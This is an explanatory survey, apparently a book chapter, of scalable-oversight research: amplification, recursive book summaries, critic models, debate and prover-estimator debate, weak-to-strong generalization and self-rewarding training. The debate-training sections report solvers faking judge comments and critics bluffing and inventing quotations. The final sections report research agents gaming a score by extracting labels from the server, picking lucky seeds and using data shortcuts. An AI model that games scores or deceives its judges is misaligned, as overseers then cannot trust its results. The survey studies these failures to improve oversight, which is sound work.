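A rater who can't follow a whole piece of work may still be able to check one part of it or decide whether a particular criticism is right. If other AI systems supply the parts or the criticism, the rater's decisions could provide a reward for work that no person can judge alone. Researchers call the goal of supervising such work *scalable oversight*. They have mainly tried splitting a task into smaller ones, giving the judge an AI assistant, and having two AI systems argue in front of the judge.

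### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018 for tasks beyond human scale. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the system answer those, and the person combines their answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer by itself, in one step. Copies of the improved system can help the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

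At first, the system answers at random and the person can answer only the simplest questions. The system learns to copy those answers. Christiano and colleagues compare amplification to AlphaZero, whose network learns from a search that plays better than the network alone. Unlike AlphaZero, which also learns from who won, amplification has no outside measure of success, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

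The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the system had to find where an item ends up when someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items many times. The helper in the person's role could look up only the effect of a single shuffle. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, it queried the system for the position after 10, then for where 10 more shuffles would move an item from there. A system that could handle 10 shuffles could therefore produce training answers for 20.

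The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed the helper only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task because a second model learned to imitate how the helper split questions.

However, the helper was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split real tasks this way. Errors can also build up. Suppose the system is right about a single shuffle 99% of the time, and each doubling of the number of shuffles requires two right answers. Its accuracy falls to 98% for two shuffles and about 53% for 64, unless something catches the mistakes.

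### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to a task that people do. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, and the books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. They estimated that each rating collected this way would cost over 50 times as much as one collected with their method.

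A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The program then joined several summaries for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until one summary remained. If each round makes the text eight times shorter, three rounds turn 100,000 words into about 200. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model, as in the backflip experiment.

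The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and many read like lists of events.

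During training, raters compared each summary only with the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. This let some errors through. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance. The model was given too little of the chapter to make this clear, and it wrote that the request was for her hand in marriage. A higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful to its input, so a rater would have no reason to mark it down.

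Splitting a book can also lose information even when no one makes a mistake. A clue in a mystery may look too minor to include until the last chapter explains it. A growing resentment may show only in small details, none of which belongs in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level. Training on every level also worked no better than training on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them.

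The tree of summaries makes errors easier to trace, but only if the reader suspects that something is wrong. A reader who doubts the marriage proposal, for example, can follow the claim down to the original passage.

### Assistants that help the judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method called *recursive reward modeling*. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, and their ratings train a reward model, which is used to train a second system. That system can help them judge an even harder task.

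For example, a person training a system to write fantasy novels might use AI assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can judge the assistants' work. The person then uses that work to rate the novel without reading all of it.

The proposal assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

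The person must also think of everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel is original, the system can earn full reward for an unoriginal one. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant propose what to check and another look for what the first missed. They leave open whether small mistakes by early assistants would lead to larger ones later, and their paper reports no experiment with the method.

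A simpler kind of assistant writes a critique of the work for the judge to read, as OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) did for computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews such work and reports that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics also invent problems.

A critic's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct reports when most of the work is sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a bug, and a critic reports 80% of the bugs but also raises a false alarm about 20% of the sound programs. A judge who believes every report will reject 80 bad programs and 180 good ones. The critic is still useful if the judge can check each report quickly, for example by running the program on an input that supposedly breaks it.

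### A weak model as critic

A critic may not need to be able to do the task itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model commented on a larger model's answers. The small model only had to suggest a useful direction, such as a condition to check, and the larger model then revised its answer.

On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the small model alone solved 40% and the larger one 71.7%. With the small model's critiques, the larger one solved 75%, only two more problems. The gain was bigger on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the share of prompts with at least one right answer out of 16 rose from 77.8% to 90.8%.

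Part of that gain may have come from having a second try. The researchers also tested harmful critiques, using ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where they could find them. With these critiques, the IFEval score was still 88.0%. On a set of difficult science questions, however, harmful critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critique seems to have mattered more there.

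Jin and colleagues then trained larger models to give the same answers without a critique that they would have given with one. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training but fell to 39.3% by the end.

In training, the researchers kept a critique only if it passed a relevance check and the revised answer was correct. This required the researchers to have the right answers, although the small model didn't need them. For a task that nobody can check, they would need another way to tell helpful critiques from harmful ones.

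### The debate game

A critic that earns no reward for finding flaws may not look hard for them. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making statements about a question and a judge decides which one wins. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

Suppose a company made 1,024 payments, and the judge has time to look up only one. Debater A says the payments add up to $500,000, but the true total is $490,000. Debater B disputes this and asks A for the totals of the first 512 payments and the last 512. If A's two figures add up to $500,000, at least one of them must be wrong. B picks a wrong one, and A has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits, A has given a false amount for a single payment, and the judge looks it up.

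If A had given the true total and split it honestly, B would have found no false figure to challenge. The judge can therefore settle a dispute about 1,024 payments by checking one of them. Thirty splits would cover more than a billion payments.

Irving and colleagues' general result assumes that the judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If the length of the debate can also grow this way and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle exactly the questions in a class called PSPACE, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains. These are the questions that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

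One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Checking every line of play could take far too long. In a debate, the system that answers "yes" plays first and the system that answers "no" plays second. The judge only has to see who wins, because if both systems play perfectly, the winner's answer is correct.

A judge who only checks proposed solutions can settle a narrower class of questions, called NP. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Such a route may be hard to find, but anyone can check it by following it. A winning strategy in a board game is usually far too large to check this way, because it has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do.

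The assumption of perfect play matters because two strong debaters might both miss the flaw in an argument, just as KataGo missed the cyclic attack despite being stronger than any human player.

### Debates about a hidden story

To test debate, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't answer alone. One solution is to hide information from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments with short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters have read. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story, and they can use quotations that a program has confirmed. In the usual comparison, called *consultancy*, the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

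In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they could not read. After a debate, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without a debate, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%.

Much of these large gains may have come from the quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story learns a lot from any genuine passage, and opposing debaters will quote passages that support both sides. Quotations would not help a judge who already has all the information but can't work out what follows from it. In earlier experiments, reading short debates had not significantly improved people's answers.

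*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. In some of these tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had weak or no effects in those tasks.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

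Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. A strong model solved a problem, and a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer and there was no critic. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

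| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two judge-critic pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic was present, treating its opinion as evidence in itself.

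Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), concludes that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. That is a problem for the original hope, because the judges who most need help may be the least able to use it.

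### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the payments example, B could add up each half and see which of A's figures was wrong. Barnes (2020) described what happens when B can't do this, known as the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Suppose A defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument. Each step looks sound, and neither A nor B knows which one is wrong. B is sure that the conclusion is false but can ask the judge to examine only one step, so B has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. Otherwise, the judge finds nothing wrong and A wins.

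B could say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a true argument with 100 steps, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives the example of a debater who breaks a simple arithmetic claim into claims about discrete logarithms, which can be extremely hard to compute. The parts are then harder to judge than the original claim.

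Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 as an answer. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses which claim to examine next and earns reward by showing that the estimator's probability was wrong.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps could fail independently, all 100 would be right only 37% of the time, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without locating the flaw. The dishonest prover can't locate it either, so whichever step it picks is sound about 99% of the time. That matches the estimator's probability, so the prover gains nothing.

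The same estimates would be unfair to an honest prover whose 100 steps are all correct. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so exposing any of them earns very little, yet together they cast doubt on a true conclusion. The theory therefore assumes that arguments are *stable*, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long proof isn't stable if the failure of any step makes the whole proof fail.

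The theory also assumes that an honest prover can break the claim down, in a reasonable number of rounds, into claims that someone can check. And it assumes that the estimator has learned to respond to the prover's strategy about as well as possible.

Guan and Hou tried to train small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both prover and estimator on questions about long stories. A stronger language model checked the final claims. The estimator was trained on the Brier score, which is also used to score forecasts. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimates were all near 50%.

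Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because training may be unable to find the strategy that is best in theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* also argues that theories of oversight must account for learning. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the prover hardly changed during training. The models never debated well enough for the researchers to test whether the method prevents obfuscated arguments.

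### Debate as a training reward

The 2018 proposal was about training models to debate, but most of the experiments above used existing models without training them further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early attempt at such training, which raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions about stories.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reported stronger results for mathematics. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve contest problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. The team also trained the same model as a critic, and the judge read its critique before deciding. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, for example,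 the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. That gain is only two percentage points, but the difference after accuracy peaked is more important. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the overoptimization experiments. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, which helps a designer who can't tell when to stop training.

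Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

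Some of the stability may have come from slower training. When the researchers added the critic, they lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value and used only half of each batch to train the solver. They also don't know exactly why the critic kept the judge accurate.

The critic needed a word limit. In early experiments without one, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

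They also weakened the judge by turning off its extended reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then often made things up, including quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate, and the solver's accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and one critique. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies add nothing, perhaps because a reply matters more once training has taught the critic to bluff.

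### Critics that learn to exaggerate

In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026), Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems and criticize solutions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

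The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In two-round debates, it sometimes wrote at first that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. It received the same reward for getting a correct solution rejected as for getting an incorrect one rejected. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The solver could still improve because training depends on differences between rewards. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. If the critic became persuasive enough to make the two rates equal, the solver would learn nothing about correctness.

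Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic when the solver can show that an attack was baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They caution that they ran each method only once and put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues think part of the difference from their own result arises because the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training.

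Training only one side of a debate may be enough. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) used best-of-n sampling (picking the best of several outputs) as a stand-in for training, and found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. But Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic. This is possibly because best-of-n sampling can only find tricks the model already uses sometimes, while longer training can develop new ones that a fixed critic can't adapt to.

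### Whether the dispute is easier to judge

Splitting, critiques and debate all rely on the judge finding part of the work, or a dispute about it, easier to judge than the whole. Kenton and colleagues tested this in several ways. When the solver wrote its solutions in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions side by side made reward hacking start sooner, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness.

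They also trained critics with the correct answers available. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's decisions may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its mind.

The scoring rule made the dispute harder to settle because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Even after the critic pointed out a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem to reach a decision. Rejecting any solution with a serious flaw would make the critic's work more useful, but the designer would then need a way to measure the quality of the reasoning.

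More capable models might make disputes easier or harder to judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticize. They also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Success rates fell in all four games as the gap grew.

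Nobody has yet shown that training with debate works on the tasks where it is most needed. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, where they could see when the judge was wrong and the critic had definite errors to point to. They warn that in open-ended research or questions of value, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds plausible.

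## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

Critiques and debates are meant to improve a supervisor's judgments. Another approach is to train the stronger model on those judgments even though some will be wrong, and rely on it to learn what the supervisor meant. For example, people who label code as safe or unsafe will make mistakes, but a model that understands code better than they do might still learn to tell the two apart.

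Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using tasks with known answers. A small language model stood in for the human supervisors, and a larger one stood in for the system that surpasses them.

### A small model as the supervisor

The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new questions. Some of its labels were wrong.
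2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to do.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

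The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR from the teacher's labels alone | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's own confident answers |
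| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 or more when the models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Training first on the replies without the preferences |

In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student got larger. Burns and colleagues therefore had the teacher train a slightly larger model, which labeled puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This helped in chess, helped only a little on the language tasks, and didn't help on the preference task.

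The preference result matters most for reward design because the students were reward models. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 75%, a PGR of 0.1 means the student is right 61.5% of the time. The researchers did not determine why students did so much worse on this task than on the language tasks. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy against them, so the results don't show how much overoptimization such a reward model could withstand.

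### Why a student can beat its teacher

A large model may already have most of the abilities it needs for a task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which ones to use. Burns and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the large model's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model. Training the large model on the teacher's flawed labels made the right answers easier to find in its activations, and a new classifier was then right 78% of the time, close to the 82% that the large model reached with full training on correct labels.

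Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for a simplified network. Each input has d dimensions, but the student has learned in pre-training that the feature it needs lies within s of them. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of examples it needs grows as s^(3/2), regardless of d. With s at 100 and d at 10,000, that is about 1,000 examples, while a learner without that pre-training would need at least about 10,000. The proof guarantees only that the student's error falls to roughly the level of the teacher's, so it is better at explaining how flawed labels can bring out existing knowledge than how the student comes to outperform its teacher.

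The teacher's errors may also be hard for the student to copy. A small model might misjudge film reviews because it reacts oddly to particular words, and a large model may learn which reviews are positive more easily than it learns those reactions. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed less often with the teacher's mistakes, even though their training rewarded agreement.

Students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. A teacher gives the same wrong label to the same question every time, so a student with unlimited examples could learn to reproduce its labels exactly, and the PGR would be 0. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. This resembles overoptimization, with the teacher's labels as the proxy. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about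 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on the preference task, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

Agreement rates also show that the student copies the teacher's errors. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the teacher's accuracy.

To discourage the student from copying the teacher, they added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's confident answers even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, and it can help only if the student's confident answers tend to be right.

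### Which labels to trust

A designer can also discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small network uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate the probability that the teacher's answer is right. This network trains on questions with known answers, which can come from a different dataset. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

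On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels the method picked from the teacher were correct, although the teacher got 52.6% of the test questions right. The table shows a 14-billion-parameter student's scores.

| Training labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Random labels from the teacher | 86.0% |
| Labels the method trusted | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

These numbers show a weakness of PGR. The student is so much better than its teacher that it would have a PGR of 0.78 before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured improvement from the student's own starting score. By that measure, random labels recovered 87% of the gain from correct labels, and trusted labels recovered 101%.

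The method worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs access to the teacher's activations, so a designer couldn't apply it directly to labels from people.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models on one set of preferences for helpful or harmless replies, then tested them on similar sets collected from different people under different instructions. Students that did well on their own dataset often did poorly on the others. The researchers think training on weak labels pulls the student toward features of one dataset, so they penalized it for moving its internal activations far from those of the original model. The penalty gave the best or tied-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained this way on a helpfulness dataset beat its teacher by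 0.33 percentage points on that dataset and fell 2.61 points behind the teacher on another.

PGR can hide such failures. One student had a PGR of about 15 on its own dataset and a negative transfer score on another. PGR gets this large when the teacher's score is just below the ceiling. If the teacher scores 70.0% and the ceiling is 70.1%, a student that scores 71.5% has a PGR of 15.

### Rewards without a teacher

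If a strong model already has the knowledge, perhaps it needs no teacher. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a reward that depends only on agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers the same question several times, and

reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

A model can be trained by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If five of eight answers to a math problem are 12 and three are 15, each 12 earns 1 and each 15 earns 0, whichever is right. *TTRL* reports that training this way came close to training on the correct answers and took the model past the accuracy of its original majority vote. This is possible because the program takes a new vote as the model changes, so what it learns on one problem can improve its votes on others.

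Other methods reward confidence. One of several formulas that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, review is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote:

reward = (1/n) × [ log p₁ + … + log pₙ ]

An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 90% earns −0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 50% earns −0.69.

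He and colleagues show that all these rewards make the model more likely to give the answers it already favors. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the more common answer by 2.7. Over three rounds, the share of right answers rises to 80%, 92% and then 97%. If the model starts with 60% wrong answers, the same training makes it wrong 97% of the time, and the reward rises by the same amount.

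Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error, only one of which can be reduced by taking more votes. The first is chance. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong one otherwise, the right answer loses a vote of eight samples outright about a quarter of the time, and a larger vote would lose less often. The second occurs when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it is right only 45% of the time, a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely. The researchers conclude that a designer generally can't detect this second kind of error without outside supervision. Their method addresses the first kind by training more cautiously on problems where the vote is unreliable.

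He et al. found that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward of this type. How soon it fell depended mainly on the model, and adjusting the training settings did not prevent the decline. The rewards were safer when the model trained on only a small set of problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. The majority-vote reward worked only for Qwen models with extra pre-training in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at science for a while, but after 500 steps it collapsed toward a single output, which guaranteed that its answers would agree. The confidence reward led to collapse in every setting.

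The researchers also gave each model correct answers for some problems and its own most common wrong answer for the rest. Most models tolerated up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse when at least 50% were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues traced the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Trained on only eight math problems with correct answers, a Llama model reached nearly its highest reward in 55 steps, while a Qwen math model took 302. But the Llama model's score on a standard mathematics test had risen by only 10.8 points, compared with 29.7 for the Qwen model. The Llama model had mostly memorized the answers, and it often gave them after reasoning that did not lead to them.

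The researchers then gave a Llama model more pre-training on mathematics and trained it to imitate worked solutions, after which it also learned from the majority-vote reward. Training on final solutions without the reasoning didn't make this possible. The method depends on outside supervision because the researchers kept only worked solutions that ended in the correct answer. They also chose the training problems by checking which ones each model could sometimes solve.

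An outside check can keep a model that learns from its own majority vote from reinforcing its mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evidence from a tool to correct the vote when the most popular answer is wrong. He et al. had a model check its own answers on problems where checking is easier than solving, and its accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse. Both methods work only where some form of checker exists.

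### Nine agents and a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to find better weak-to-strong methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including one that trains the student to write critiques for the teacher, and reached a PGR of 0.23.

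The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned a PGR score. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. As in AlphaEvolve, the score guided a search and did not retrain the agents.

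After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. They had worked 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit results without limit.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents did best when each began with a different, vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the researchers' score. A fixed sequence of research steps also made them less effective.

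One of their methods, which reached 0.78, treats the teacher as a witness whose reliability varies. It has four steps:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is right on each kind of example, based on its confidence, the student's opinion and how stable that opinion is.
3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each label, and train the student on these probabilities.
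4. Repeat the estimate with the trained student's opinions in place of the untrained one's, and train again.

Suppose the student initially gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better falls to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

so the method still favors A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 31%, and the method favors B.

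### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to two other tasks, judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat replies | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | Lower | 0.75 | Below 0 |

On programming, the best method still scored about twice as high as the best method the researchers had tuned. The tuned method relied heavily on the student model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

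Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production, but this trial tested only one method. Anthropic's summary calls that method the agents' most effective, while the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method above, which scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

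Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the first step. Claude Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the replies, so the method had little to combine with the teacher's labels. They had asked the model only to choose immediately between A and B, and letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal. But they acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

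### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game. They checked that the student couldn't answer from memory, and they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty revealed nothing. They also collected programs from many different models, so that no single model's style would give the answer away. The agents found ways around these precautions:

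- **Shortcuts in the data.** In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In programming, an agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which models made more mistakes.
- **Lucky random seeds.** A seed sets the random choices in a training run, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best model, used it to train the next one and repeated the process.
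- **Labels taken from the server.** An agent could change one prediction and resubmit. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right. The agents used this on the five test questions they were least sure about.
- **Running the programs.** Agents wrote tests for the programs they had to judge and ran them, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

Picking the best seed can raise a method's score substantially. If a method's PGR varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.075 above the method's average. Extracting five labels adds very little to the score on a test with 1,000 questions, but an agent with unlimited submissions could extract all of them.

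The researchers hadn't predicted any of these hacks, and when they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. At more practical limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks. Testing on harder problems from the same field didn't reliably catch the shortcuts either, because the patterns they relied on held there too.

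Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, which required deciding what counted as cheating. *TTRL* rewards a model for choosing the most common answer, and running a program is usually a good way to check it. Both methods were hacks here because the researchers wanted to learn how to train a student from a weak teacher, and these methods ignored the teacher. PGR didn't measure whether a method served that purpose, so a person who understood the purpose had to read what the agents had done.

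This experiment illustrates the problem of reward design for systems that surpass their designers. The agents outperformed the researchers at a task with a measured result, but the measurement was valid only because the researchers could recognize when a high score had the wrong cause. The researchers could follow the agents' methods, and understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have. Wen and colleagues expect that optimizing only for the score will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify.

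### A second experiment with stricter rules

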